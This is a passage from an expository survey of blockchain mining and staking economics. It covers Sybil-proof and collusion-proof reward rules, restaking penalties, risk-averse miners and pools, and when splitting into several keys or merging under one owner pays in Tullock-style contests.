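Anonymity corresponds to Chen and colleagues' symmetry axiom, and the other two axioms correspond to collusion-proofness and Sybil-proofness. There is no separate budget axiom. In *Anonymized Risk Sharing*, a study of how groups can share risks without knowing who their members are, Jiao, Kou and colleagues (2022) point out that Leshno and Strack state their axioms in terms of the probabilities of winning one whole block. If somebody always wins, those probabilities add up to 1 without any further assumption. Chen and colleagues start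 from expected rewards, which have no fixed total, so they have to state a budget condition and can ask what happens when they relax it.

Leshno and Strack conclude that a protocol must either give up some decentralization or use a reward scheme equivalent to Bitcoin's. The generalized proportional rules differ only mildly from Bitcoin's scheme, since each divides whatever it pays out in the same proportions.

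Kitti (2018), in *Allocating rights to mine blocks*, had already proved a narrower result about who may enter the mining contest. Suppose a protocol admits each entrant with probability $p$, without taking payments or messages. A miner who enters under two names gets at least one of them admitted with probability $2p(1-p) + p^2 = 2p - p^2$. Sybil-proofness requires this to be at most $p$, which holds only if $p$ is 0 or 1. If $p$ is 0, nobody solves the puzzle, so the protocol must admit everyone, as Bitcoin does. Kitti needs no condition about merging, because the puzzle then decides who wins.

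Any alternative that is also symmetric and Sybil-proof must therefore involve payments or messages. Kitti suggests contests in which the chance of getting a right to mine is proportional to the amount paid. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, in *Tullock Contests in the Wild*, attribute the popularity of such contests in blockchains partly to their Sybil-proofness.

### Penalties

A participant may also split into several identities to reduce a penalty. In proof of stake, participants called validators pledge coins, and the protocol confiscates some or all of them for misbehaviour. Restaking lets validators pledge the same coins to several services at once, such as bridges between blockchains.

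*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, begins with a validator who has 200 coins and wants to carry out an attack that needs only 100. If the protocol confiscates everything an attacking identity has pledged, a validator who holds all the coins under one name loses all 200. A validator who splits them evenly between two names can attack with one and lose only 100.

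Confiscating only the stake that the attack needed can fail to remove this advantage. Chitra and colleagues examine a rule of this kind, which subtracts the group's surplus stake from each attacking identity's penalty. In their example, validators have pledged 3.5 units to a service, and an attack on it needs two thirds of that, or 2.33. One attacker contributes 1 unit and another contributes 1.5, which together exceed the requirement by 0.17, so the second attacker loses 1.33. But if the second attacker splits into identities with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 units, each identity's penalty is reduced by 0.17, and that attacker's total penalty falls to about 1.

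The remedy is again to make the penalty proportional, by taking the same fraction $\phi$ of every attacking identity's stake. An attacker who splits a stake of $a + b$ between two identities then loses $\phi a + \phi b$, the same as with one identity, so splitting does not reduce the penalty.

The attacker may still gain by holding some stake back. The threshold determines how much the attackers on a service lose in total, so an attacker who commits less leaves more of the bill to its accomplices. It also gets a smaller share of the profit. Suppose that a successful attack is worth $\pi$ and needs stake $K$, that the attacker commits $x$, and that its accomplices commit $y$. Its net gain under the common-fraction rule is

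$$(\pi - K) \cdot \frac{x}{x + y}.$$

If the attack is worth more than the stake it needs, the attacker's payoff grows with $x$, so committing everything is best. With two services, the attacker loses the larger of two fractions, and committing less can be more profitable if one of the services is worth less than the stake needed to attack it.

Chitra and colleagues conclude that no penalty rule in a broad class can deter both forms of splitting in every case. The class consists of rules that charge the same total however many identities the attacker uses, never take more than the attacker's stake, and take enough to bring the attacking stake back down to the threshold. Their proof treats the penalty rate as fixed while one attacker withdraws stake, although under the common-fraction rule the rate rises when stake leaves. The impossibility is also a worst-case result, and they show that the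 common-fraction rule deters an attacker from both using several attacking identities and holding stake back when both services are lucrative enough.

### Miners who dislike risk

The uniqueness theorems assume risk-neutral miners. A risk-averse miner prefers a guaranteed tenth of a block to a 10 per cent chance of a whole one. Economists represent this preference with a utility function $U$ in which each extra coin adds less than the one before. If $U(0) = 0$, then twice the utility of half a block exceeds the utility of a whole block, or $2U(1/2) > U(1)$. With $U(r) = \sqrt{r}$, for example, half a block has a utility of about 0.71 and a whole block has a utility of 1.

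Chen and colleagues prove that if all miners have the same risk-averse utility function, no symmetric rule that pays each block's reward to one winner can be both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof, unless it never pays anyone. The result holds even for weak budget balance and the weak version of collusion-proofness. Here $x_i(h)$ stands for the probability that key $i$ wins the whole reward. The proof is short:

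1. Take a miner who wins with a probability $x$ greater than 0, and split it into two keys with half the hash rate each. By symmetry, both keys win with the same probability $q$.
2. If the rule is Sybil-proof, the split cannot raise the total probability, so $2q \leq x$.
3. Now suppose that the two keys belong to two different people. Separately, each has an expected utility of $q \cdot U(1)$.
4. If they merge and share equally, each has an expected utility of $x \cdot U(1/2)$. This is at least $2q \cdot U(1/2)$, which is greater than $q \cdot U(1)$ whenever $q$ is above 0. If $q$ is 0, they had nothing before and gain something by merging.

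Both people gain in either case, so the rule is not collusion-proof. Under Bitcoin's rule, two miners who each have 10 per cent of the hash rate and the square-root utility function would each have an expected utility of 0.1 if they mined separately. Together, they win 20 per cent of the time and split the block reward equally, which raises each miner's expected utility to about 0.14 while leaving their average income unchanged. The argument does not assume budget balance, so a protocol cannot prevent such mergers by paying out less.

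Miners who enjoy risk do not cause this problem. Like people who buy lottery tickets, they value half a block reward at no more than half of a whole one. They would rather keep their separate chances of the full reward than share a coalition's winnings, however the coalition divides them. Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is collusion-proof for such miners even when coalition members can divide the reward in any way.

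Real miners behave as if they were risk-averse. Chen and colleagues regard the ubiquity of mining pools as strong evidence of this, although a miner may also join a pool to avoid the cost of running its own full copy of the Bitcoin software. In September 2019, the largest pool had roughly 20 per cent of the total hash rate. Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *DECENT-BRM*, report that by January 2024 Foundry USA had about 29 per cent, AntPool about 16 and F2Pool 14, a combined 59 per cent. A single pool, GHash.IO, had 55 per cent in June 2014. Public trust in Bitcoin fell, and the pool promised to stay below 40 per cent.

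A pool must divide its winnings among accounts it cannot identify, so it needs a rule that still works when members split or merge their accounts. Jiao and colleagues set four conditions for such a rule. Joining the pool must leave each member's average income unchanged, and no member may ever owe money. Payments may depend on whether the pool wins the block but not on which member found it. Finally, if two members merge their accounts, everyone else's payments must stay the same. The only rule that meets all four conditions pays out when the pool wins and gives each member a share in proportion to its hash rate.

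But *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) points out that when members can join more than one pool, proportional sharing can make it profitable for a large participant to divide its stake among several pools under different names. The paper instead proposes paying members by the Shapley value, which is what they add to the pool, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined. This payment rule resists the attack at some equilibria.

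Srivastava and Gujar ask whether a different block reward could make pools unattractive. They model a newcomer who is tiny compared with the network and cares about average reward, risk and the cost of switching between pools. They prove that mining alone can never be more attractive than joining a pool if the reward for a block does not depend on who mined earlier blocks. FruitChains, a protocol that does use the chain's history, makes a lone miner's income steadier, but it does the same for pools, so newcomers still prefer to join one.

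Srivastava and Gujar's proposal divides each block's reward among everyone who has mined a block before. In their model, this makes mining alone an equilibrium strategy. But the model treats all the pools and other miners as a single player, so it does not cover the case where many miners choose at the same time.

### Paying every miner for every block

The impossibility result depends on paying one winner. If the protocol instead divides each reward among all the miners in proportion to their hash rates, no miner faces any risk. With a reward of 6 coins, miners with hash rates (4, 1, 1) receive 4, 1 and 1 for every block. If the two small miners merged, they would receive 2 coins, the same total as before. Because the rewards are certain, miners' attitudes to risk don't matter, and each prefers more coins to fewer. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies again, and Chen and colleagues conclude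 that this version of the proportional rule withstands both attacks for miners with any utility function.

Partial solutions make such payments possible, at least approximately. In effect, the protocol does what a mining pool does, but for all miners at once. The approximation matters most to small miners. Someone with a millionth of the total hash rate waits nineteen years on average for a block under Bitcoin's rule. If the protocol recorded 1,024 partial solutions per block, that miner would find one about once a week. For the miner to be paid daily on average, the protocol would have to record about 7,000 per block. Income still varies somewhat with any finite number of partial solutions, so a pool can still offer its members slightly steadier income. Chen and colleagues leave open how best to record all the partial solutions on the blockchain.

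Dividing the reward also does not change who picks the transactions. In Bitcoin, the miner who finds a block both collects the reward and chooses the block's transactions. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and their scheme solves only the reward problem. The first miner to find a full solution still assembles the block, so one randomly chosen miner picks the transactions each time.

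That power can be worth money because users attach fees to their transactions and may offer bribes to have a rival's transaction left out. If the miner who assembles the block keeps this income, it again goes to a single miner, and risk-averse miners have the same reason as before to pool it. The protocol could divide the fees among all miners too, but it cannot divide bribes paid outside it. In a conventional pool, the manager assembles the block for all the members, so a pool with 29 per cent of the hash rate can choose the transactions in about 29 per cent of blocks, however the protocol divides the reward.

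## Splitting into several miners when rivals respond

If hash rates are fixed, a miner gains nothing from a second key under the proportional rule. If miners choose their hash rates, splitting still gains an owner nothing when they run all their keys as one business. But the owner can push rivals to scale back by committing to run each key as an independent, competing miner. With ten equal miners, this can nearly triple the owner's profit.

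### The mining contest and its equilibrium

In the mining contest, miner $i$'s profit is its share of the reward minus the cost of its hash rate, or $x_i - c_i q_i$. Here $x_i = q_i/Q$, where $Q$ is the total hash rate. One more unit of hash rate raises the miner's reward at the rate

$$\frac{1 - x_i}{Q}.$$

Each unit of hash rate earns $1/Q$, but adding a unit lowers the earnings of every unit already running, including the miner's own. The larger a miner's share, the more of this loss it bears. A miner adds hash rate until the extra reward equals the extra cost, so its equilibrium share is $x_i = 1 - c_i Q$. A miner stays out if this value is negative.

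If $m$ miners all have unit cost $c$, each has a share of $1/m$. Solving for the hash rates gives

$$Q = \frac{m-1}{mc}, \qquad q_i = \frac{m-1}{m^2 c}, \qquad \text{profit} = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{m-1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

Suppose ten miners compete for 100 dollars per block and a unit of hash rate costs one dollar. Each runs 9 units, collects 10 dollars on average and keeps 1. Together they spend 90 of the 100 dollars.

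Arnosti and Weinberg solve the contest for unequal costs. Their model is formally identical to one that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is why economists call such games Tullock contests. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which no miner randomises. It depends on a threshold $c^*$, the number that makes the shares add up to 1:

$$x_i = \max\left(1 - \frac{c_i}{c^*},\, 0\right), \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{c^*}.$$

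Miners with unit costs below $c^*$ take part, and each earns a profit of $x_i^2$. Small cost differences have large effects. If two miners take part and one has a unit cost 20 per cent below the other's, the cheaper miner runs at least 20 per cent of the total hash rate. A miner takes part if and only if the percentages by which cheaper miners undercut it add up to less than 100. If three miners undercut it by 20 per cent and five by 10 per cent, the sum is 110 and it stays out. With unit costs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, only the first seven miners take part, and the two cheapest run more than two thirds of the total hash rate.

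### The same machines under more keys

Suppose one of the ten equal miners divides its 9 units among nine keys and changes nothing else. Kiffer and Rajaraman write out the sum. If the owner's keys run $q_1, \ldots, q_k$, which add up to $q$, and rivals run $H$, the owner earns

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\left(\frac{1}{q+H} - c\right) = q\left(\frac{1}{q+H} - c\right).$$

The owner still collects 10 dollars and spends 9 regardless of the number of keys, so if each key costs even a cent per block to maintain, the eight extra keys reduce its profit by eight cents. Using more or fewer units in total does not help either, because 9 is already the best reply to the rivals' 81.

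Splitting the same hash rate across several keys does not change how rivals respond. A rival's best hash rate depends on the total that everyone else runs, and the split leaves that total unchanged. The owner can gain only by using the keys to do something that a single miner would not do.

### Keys that compete with each other

Now suppose the owner binds each of its $k$ keys to maximise that key's own profit, and every miner chooses its hash rate again. The contest has $m + k - 1$ independent contestants, each earning $1/(m+k-1)^2$, so the owner's total is

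$$\frac{k}{(m+k-1)^2}.$$

With ten miners and nine committed keys, this is 9/324, or about 0.028, compared with 0.010 for a single key. The table shows results for other numbers of keys, again with a reward of 100 dollars and a cost of one dollar per unit.

| Owner's keys | Owner's hash rate | Owner's share of the total | Owner's profit | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
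| 2 | 16.5 | 18% | $1.65 | $0.83 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 31% | $2.37 | $0.59 |
| 9 | 47.2 | 50% | $2.78 | $0.31 |
| 20 | 66.6 | 69% | $2.38 | $0.12 |
| 81 | 89.0 | 90% | $1.00 | $0.01 |

The owner runs each key as if it were a separate miner, counting the loss that a new machine causes to that key's earnings but not the loss to its other keys. The nine keys together therefore run far more hash rate than the owner would choose with a single key. That makes mining less profitable for the nine rivals, who each cut back from 9 units to about 5.2. The owner's profit per unit of hash rate falls, but it runs five times as many units.

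The owner's total is highest at $k = m - 1$, where it equals $1/(4(m-1))$. Splitting earns more than a single key when $k$ is strictly between 1 and $(m-1)^2$, which is 81 for ten miners. With two miners, $m - 1$ and $(m-1)^2$ both equal 1, so splitting never increases the owner's total. In the earlier example of two miners who each net 25 dollars, a miner that committed two keys would net only about 22.

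At the best number of keys, the owner runs exactly half the total hash rate, while an outsider who looked only at keys would see eighteen equal miners. Nakamoto's security condition requires honest miners to hold a majority of computing power, and the other miners together fall just short of one.

Arnosti and Weinberg's formula implies that miners with cheap power gain most from splitting. As long as no rival drops out, an owner's best number of keys is the sum of its rivals' unit costs divided by its own unit cost. Even when there are only two miners, with unit costs of 1 and 1.5, the cheaper one can gain by splitting in two, but its profit rises only from 0.360 to 0.367 of the reward.

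### When every miner splits

An owner facing $N$ rival keys does best with $N$ keys of its own. Suppose ten owners start with one key each. The first to act chooses 9 keys. The second then faces 17 other keys and chooses 17, the third chooses 33, and the fourth chooses 65. There are then 130 keys, and the first owner earns about 5 cents per block from its 9, down from a dollar before anyone split.

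If all $m$ owners use $k$ keys each, each owner earns $1/(m^2 k)$, so they would all be best off with one key each. But an owner earns the most when it has as many keys as everyone else combined. Three or more equal owners cannot all do this, so if keys are free, they keep adding them without limit. Profits approach zero as the number of keys grows, which Kiffer and Rajaraman call a tragedy of the commons.

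Such a race does little harm to the protocol. Total hash rate rises from 90 units towards 100, which makes the chain more expensive to attack, and if all owners split equally, their shares do not change. The concentration in the table arises because only one owner splits.

### Two different tests of resistance

Kiffer and Rajaraman derive both the gain and the race in an appendix, but discount them because the calculation lets a miner choose $k$ by anticipating the equilibrium that $k$ would produce. If a miner in an existing equilibrium spreads its current hash rate over several keys, its utility at that moment does not change. They conclude that a Sybil attack does not increase the attacker's utility under either a fixed reward or HaPPY-Mine.

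This is correct for a miner who deviates while rivals do not respond. But Kiffer and Rajaraman judge mergers by the equilibrium that follows. Under that test, a fixed reward encourages splitting whenever there are at least three equal miners. HaPPY-Mine also encourages splitting. If its reward has begun to shrink in inverse proportion to total hash rate, Kiffer and Rajaraman's equilibrium formulas imply that one of ten equal miners would earn 2.6 times its original profit by committing nine keys, compared with 2.8 times under a fixed reward.

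The appendix omits a better reason for treating the two attacks differently. Miners who merge under one owner have every reason to act as one, but an owner who splits has every reason to stop its keys from competing with each other. Once the nine rivals have cut back to a combined 47.2 units, an owner free to coordinate its keys would reduce its hash rate from 47.2 units to 21.5 and net 9.8 dollars per block instead of 2.8. Rivals who expected this would not have cut back so far. Unless the owner can commit its keys to competing, the only equilibrium is the original one, in which the owner runs 9 units and nets one dollar per block.

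### Sybil-commitment-proofness

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna formalise the stronger test with a two-stage game. In the first stage, each participant commits a number of identities and declares what each identity will try to maximise. In the second, everyone learns how many identities there are and what they are maximising, and the identities play a Nash equilibrium. Each participant receives the total that its identities earn, minus the cost of creating them. A game is Sybil-commitment-proof if, for any number of participants, it is a dominant strategy to commit a single identity that maximises the participant's true utility.

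Their main example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that produces $x_i$ earns $x_i(\beta - X)$, where $X$ is total output and $\beta$ is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of making a unit. Producing the same amount under two names changes neither the price nor the firm's profit, so the game is Sybil-proof in the ordinary sense. But when $n$ independent firms compete, each earns $\beta^2/(n+1)^2$, which resembles the profit in the mining contest.

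With $\beta = 10$, an identity cost of 0.001 and 10 rival identities, a firm's best choice is to commit 11 identities, which earn about 2.26 in total, compared with 0.69 for one identity. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also simulate traders who exploit price differences between two markets, and find that a trader gains by committing a second identity.

They prove that a symmetric game can pass the test only if the participants' combined payoff in equilibrium shrinks very fast as their number grows, roughly in proportion to $n/2^n$. The argument is simplest when identities are free. Let $u(n)$ be what each of $n$ identities earns. A participant who commits two identities instead of one earns $2u(n+1)$ instead of $u(n)$, so the game passes only if

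$$u(n+1) \leq \frac{u(n)}{2}.$$

Each newcomer must therefore at least halve what everyone earns. If a lone participant would earn $R$, then $n$ participants can earn at most $nR/2^{n-1}$ in total. For ten participants, that is about 2 per cent of $R$. Ten miners in the mining contest keep 10 per cent of the reward, which exceeds this bound. A mechanism that pays each of $n$ identities exactly $R/2^{n-1}$ reaches the bound, but if $R$ were 100 dollars, it would pay ten people only about 20 cents each.

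The theorem also allows identities to cost something, provided the cost falls at least as fast as the inverse square of their number. This condition is too loose to support Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's conclusion that a broad class of games with proportional sharing, including the mining contest, fails the test. When identities are costly, the halving applies to what participants earn after paying for them, so their combined payoff before that cost can be higher by $n$ times the cost of one identity.

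In the mining contest with ten miners, a second committed key raises the owner's profit from 1.00 to 1.65 dollars, and each further key adds less. A charge of 66 cents per key per block would therefore deter the first miner from splitting, although it is less than the inverse square of ten, which is one dollar on this scale. When the keys stay under common management, any charge is enough to deter splitting.

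A charge of 1.75 dollars would deter splitting for any number of equal miners. But with eight miners, each earns only 1.56 dollars before the charge, so at most seven could take part without losing money. A protocol that charged this much to stop large miners from posing as several would also keep out small miners.

### When a commitment is credible

Before Bitcoin existed, economists had studied how a company can sometimes earn more by dividing itself into units that compete with each other, a practice they call divisionalization. *Divisionalization in contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2001) determines when it is profitable to send several agents into a contest. It cites a 1996 paper by Baye, Crocker and Ju on divisions, franchises and divestiture in markets with few firms. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) finds that merging can also be profitable, depending on the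 number of contestants and how strongly effort affects the outcome.

The owner gains from its extra keys because they let it commit to a high hash rate. If it could instead bind itself to run 47.2 units under a single key before its nine rivals chose their hash rates, the rivals would cut back just as far and the owner would make the same 2.78 dollars. No other hash rate would earn it more. A protocol that could verify every miner's identity would therefore not remove the advantage if miners could commit in other ways. *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests Between Groups* credits Dixit with a similar result from 1987 on the incentive to commit in contests.

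Buying machines is one such way, because the puzzle's difficulty reveals the total hash rate and rivals can respond to a new warehouse without knowing who owns it. But while the rivals still run 81 units, an owner running 47.2 loses about 10 dollars per block. It recovers the money only if rivals then sell machines or switch them off and the new equilibrium lasts more than six times as long as the adjustment. Buying machines also commits the owner only to the part of the cost it has already paid. If most of the cost is electricity, the owner can still switch the machines off, so rivals have reason to doubt that it will keep running them at a loss.

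A smart contract could hold a deposit that the owner forfeits if it cuts back the mining done with its keys. The contract cannot observe machines, but it can count the blocks each key finds. In the example with eighteen equal contestants, each key finds about eight blocks a day, so a month's record would reveal a large cut, but not whether the owner had cut back deliberately or had lost power.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also discuss handing decisions to third parties, including AI systems. An owner could give each key to a separate agent that maximises only that key's profit. This works only if the owner cannot replace the agents or give them new instructions. Rivals would want evidence that the owner cannot do either, because secret coordination would yield 9.8 dollars, compared with 2.8 from competition.

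Separately managed firms offer stronger evidence, especially if each manager's pay depends only on that firm's profit. But small firms may have higher costs. Arnosti and Weinberg model economies of scale by dividing the reward in proportion to $q_i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and prove that at most $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ miners can then take part. If $\alpha$ is 1.05, doubling a miner's investment multiplies its weight by 2.07. For one of ten equal miners, the best number of separate firms then falls from nine to four, and splitting raises the owner's profit only from 55 to 95 cents. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, at most eleven miners can take part, and an owner who split into two firms would lose its entire profit of 10 cents.

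## Why fewer than half the miners gain nothing by merging

When identical miners compete for a fixed block reward, those who merge under one owner lose money unless they make up at least two thirds of all miners. The owner cuts its hash rate, but the outsiders increase theirs and get most of the benefit. Kiffer and Rajaraman prove that under HaPPY-Mine, their scheme in which the reward shrinks as total hash rate grows, miners also gain nothing by merging if they make up at most half of a large number of identical miners. These results depend on the outsiders' response, because any two miners could gain by cutting back together if outsiders kept their hash rates unchanged.

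### The threshold for a fixed reward

In the mining contest, each of $n$ identical miners earns a profit of $1/n^2$ of the reward. If $k$ of $m$ miners merge and act as one, $m-k+1$ contestants remain, and the merged miner earns $1/(m-k+1)^2$. Separately, its members earned $k/m^2$. Merging therefore pays only if

$$k(m-k+1)^2 < m^2.$$

This condition becomes simpler in terms of the number of contestants that remain, $n = m-k+1$. The difference between the two sides factorises:

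$$m^2 - k n^2 = (m-n)\bigl(m - n(n-1)\bigr).$$

The first factor is positive for any real merger, so merging pays exactly when $n(n-1)$ is less than $m$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k > m + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{4m+1}}{2}.$$

A merger that leaves $n$ of $m$ original contestants, counting the merged group as one, is profitable only if $n(n-1) < m$. With ten miners, it can therefore leave three contestants (3 × 2 = 6) but not four (4 × 3 = 12), so at least eight miners must merge. With a hundred miners, at least 91 must. In general, a profitable merger has to leave out fewer than $\sqrt{m}$ miners. The smallest fraction that can profit is two thirds, when two of three miners merge and raise their joint profit from 2/9 of the reward to 1/4. Merging fewer than half the miners is therefore never profitable, though the true threshold is well above half.

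The table uses the earlier example, with ten miners, a reward of 100 dollars per block and a cost of one dollar per unit of hash rate.

| Miners who merge | Contestants left | Joint profit before (dollars) | Joint profit after (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.00 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 4 | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 8.00 | 11.11 |
| 9 | 2 | 9.00 | 25.00 |

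Suppose five of the ten miners merge. Before the merger, they run 45 of the 90 units. Each considers how an extra machine affects its own earnings but ignores the effect on the other four. A single owner counts the loss on all the group's machines, so it switches some off. Each remaining machine then earns more, and the outsiders add machines, which gives the owner reason to cut back further. In the new equilibrium, the owner and the five outsiders each run 13.9 units, for a total of 83.3.

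The merger raises the miners' combined profit from 10 dollars to 16.67, because they spend less to compete for the same 100 dollars. But the five outsiders collect 13.89 dollars of that profit, or 2.78 each instead of 1. The five merged miners share the other 2.78 dollars, or 56 cents each.

### What changes when the reward shrinks

HaPPY-Mine divides the reward in proportion to hash rate, as Bitcoin does, but the total reward depends on the total hash rate $H$:

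$$r(H) = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{Q}{H}\right)^{\delta}\right).$$

The designer chooses $Q$ and $\delta$. The reward stays at its maximum until the total hash rate reaches $Q$, and $\delta$ sets how steeply it falls after that. If $\delta$ is 0, the reward is fixed, and if $\delta$ is 1, the reward is half its maximum when the total hash rate is $2Q$.

HaPPY-Mine is designed to stop a few low-cost miners from dominating. Suppose a network runs one unit of hash rate for a reward of 1, and a newcomer can run machines for 0.25 per unit. Under a fixed reward, the newcomer would profit most by doubling the network's hash rate. Under HaPPY-Mine with $Q = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the newcomer would profit most by adding just over a third. In the earlier example with unit costs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, only seven miners take part under a fixed reward, but 25 do under HaPPY-Mine with the same settings.

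Kiffer and Rajaraman find three kinds of equilibrium. For $m$ identical miners with unit cost $c$, where $m$ is greater than $\delta + 1$, the total hash rate is

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m-1}{mc} & \text{if this is below } Q, \\[2ex] Q & \text{if } \dfrac{m-\delta-1}{mc} \le Q \le \dfrac{m-1}{mc}, \\[2ex] \left(Q^{\delta}\, \dfrac{m-\delta-1}{mc}\right)^{1/(\delta+1)} & \text{if } Q < \dfrac{m-\delta-1}{mc}. \end{cases}$$

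Take the same ten miners and let $\delta$ be 1:

- If $Q$ is above 90 units, the miners stop at 90 anyway, as under a fixed reward.
- If $Q$ is between 80 and 90, they stop exactly at $Q$. Just below it, another unit would earn more than it costs, and just above it, less. The miners can divide this total in many ways, so there are many equilibria.
- If $Q$ is below 80, they go past it. With $Q = 45$, they run 60 units and share 75 dollars, so each nets 1.50.

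The lower hash rate also makes the chain cheaper to attack. If the coin's value quadruples, total hash rate quadruples under a fixed reward, but with $\delta = 1$ and a hash rate already above $Q$, it only doubles. Kiffer and Rajaraman therefore suggest setting $Q$ to a conservative estimate of the hash rate that would make an attack too expensive.

The lemma on mergers covers all three cases. Suppose $k$ of $m$ identical miners act as one and share the profit equally. If $k$ is at most $m/2$ and $m$ is large enough, no member earns more in the new equilibrium than before. For instance, with $Q = 45$ and $\delta = 1$, if five of the ten miners merged, their joint profit would fall from 7.50 dollars to 4.56.

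However, the falling reward makes some larger mergers more attractive, because a cutback now also increases the total reward. By merging, seven of the ten miners would raise their joint profit from 10.50 dollars to 11.86, whereas under a fixed reward they would lower it.

The result also depends on $m$ being large, a condition Kiffer and Rajaraman omit from their summary. With only five miners, $\delta = 2$, $Q = 20$ and the same costs, each miner earns 7.56 dollars, so two of them earn 15.12 dollars in total. If those two merge, they earn 16.16 dollars, even though they are a minority. The proof works for at least $2\delta + 8$ miners in one case and $\delta + 9$ in others, so twelve are enough when $\delta$ is 2. The result for a fixed reward does not require $m$ to be large.

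When the total stops at $Q$, the proof also assumes that identical miners run equal hash rates. With $Q = 80$ and $\delta = 2$, each of the ten miners could run anything from 5.3 to 16 units in some equilibrium. Two miners at the bottom of that range could gain by merging if the merger also moved them to the top.

### Mergers in other markets

Economists had found the same effect in ordinary markets. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that a merger can reduce the joint profit of the merging firms under Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. The merged firm produces less, which raises the price, but its rivals produce more and get most of the benefit. In the simplest version, with identical firms and a price that falls linearly with total output, a merger is profitable only if at least 80 per cent of the firms join it.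 Economists call this the merger paradox because real firms merge in much smaller groups.

In *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2002) derive the exact threshold for a profitable merger in contests where firms compete for market share by spending on promotion. Their formula matches the one for miners under a fixed reward. Contests encourage slightly more merging than Cournot competition does. With ten identical firms, at least eight must merge to profit in a contest, compared with nine in a Cournot market.

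Even a profitable merger may never form, because each member would prefer to be an outsider. If eight of the ten miners merge and share equally, each gets 1.39 dollars. If one refuses and the other seven merge anyway, the one who refused earns 6.25 dollars. If all ten merged, each would get nearly 10 dollars, but a miner who stayed out while the other nine merged would earn 25. Kräkel and Sliwka model this as a bidding game in which every owner can make offers for every other firm. Sellers demand what they would earn by staying out, and with five or more firms, no merger happens in equilibrium.

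A merged owner must also decide whether to keep several competing products or close all but one. In *Merger and collusion in contests*, Huck, Konrad and Müller (2001) show that the choice depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. The owner does better by spreading effort over several products if doubling the effort behind one less than doubles its weight in the contest, and by concentrating on one product if it more than doubles the weight. Under Bitcoin's proportional rule, doubling the effort exactly doubles the weight, so a merged miner earns the same with one key or many. According to Kräkel and Sliwka, Huck and colleagues also found that every merger is profitable if economies of scale are strong enough.

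### Merging without cutting back

A merger costs its members money because rivals expect the new owner to cut production. The owner would do better if it could commit to keeping production up. *The Merger-Paradox* (Fan and Wolfstetter, 2014) proposes a way to make that commitment in Cournot markets. The merged firms stay open as separate subsidiaries, and each manager's pay rises with the subsidiary's own profit and falls with the profits of the other subsidiaries, which makes the managers compete aggressively. If rivals know about the pay scheme, they produce less, and the merger never loses money.

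In the mining contest, an owner who can commit several keys to competing independently earns the most by running as many keys as it has rivals. If three of the ten miners merged, they would face seven outsiders, and committing seven keys would raise their joint profit from 3.00 dollars to 3.57. Five miners would gain nothing by merging, because their best choice would be to keep competing as five. So the claim that a minority cannot gain by merging holds only if the merged owner cannot commit its keys in this way.

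Whether a minority gains by merging also depends on what its rivals have committed to. Kräkel and Sliwka consider firms whose owners all publicly reward managers for sales as well as profit. This makes competition so fierce that each of $n$ firms earns only $1/(n(n^2-2n+2))$ of the prize. With five firms and a prize of 100 dollars, two firms together earn 2.35 dollars. If they merge, they earn 2.50 dollars, because removing an aggressive competitor is worth more to them than the small profit it earned. A minority can therefore gain here, provided that managers can see each other's pay schemes before they decide how much to spend.

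### If the outsiders stay put

Suppose again that five of the ten miners act as one under a fixed reward, but the other five keep running their 45 units. The group does best by running $\sqrt{100 \times 45} - 45$, or about 22.1 units, which raises its joint profit from 5.00 dollars to 10.84 dollars. After the outsiders adjust, the group's profit falls to 2.78 dollars.

Even two miners can raise their joint profit from $2.00 to $2.29 by cutting their combined hash rate from 18 units to 12.9, if the other miners don't change theirs. The equilibrium of the mining contest is therefore not a strong equilibrium, meaning one that no coalition can improve on while outsiders play as before.

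Splitting has the opposite pattern. The table compares five miners merging with one miner committing nine keys, in dollars per block.

| | Rivals keep their hash rates | Rivals move to a new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten miners splits into nine keys | No gain: 1.00 before and after | Gain: from 1.00 to 2.78 |
| Five of ten miners act as one | Gain: from 5.00 to 10.84 | Loss: from 5.00 to 2.78 |

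Splitting is profitable only if rivals respond by mining less, while merging fewer than half the miners is profitable only if rivals don't respond by mining more. Kiffer and Rajaraman can therefore report resistance to both attacks only because they make a different assumption about rivals for each.

HaPPY-Mine increases the temporary gain from a merger. With $Q = 45$ and $\delta = 1$, the outsiders run 30 units before the merger. If they keep running 30, five merged miners do best by cutting their combined total from 30 units to 15, which restores the full reward of 100 dollars. Their joint profit rises from 7.50 dollars to 18.33, then falls to 4.56 once the outsiders adjust.

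### Secrecy and delay

Outsiders can respond even to a secret merger, because they can infer the total hash rate from the puzzle's difficulty. When the five miners in the fixed-reward example cut back, the total falls from 90 units to 67.1, and an outsider can work out that its best reply is now about 18 units instead of 9. If the five merged secretly without cutting back, nobody would notice, but they would earn the same as before.

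The cutback also lowers the five miners' profit at first, from 5.00 dollars per ten minutes to 2.45. Until the protocol lowers the difficulty, blocks arrive more slowly and each unit of hash rate still earns 1.11 dollars per ten minutes, so the miners make less by running fewer units. They start to gain only when the difficulty falls, which is also when the outsiders find it worthwhile to expand.

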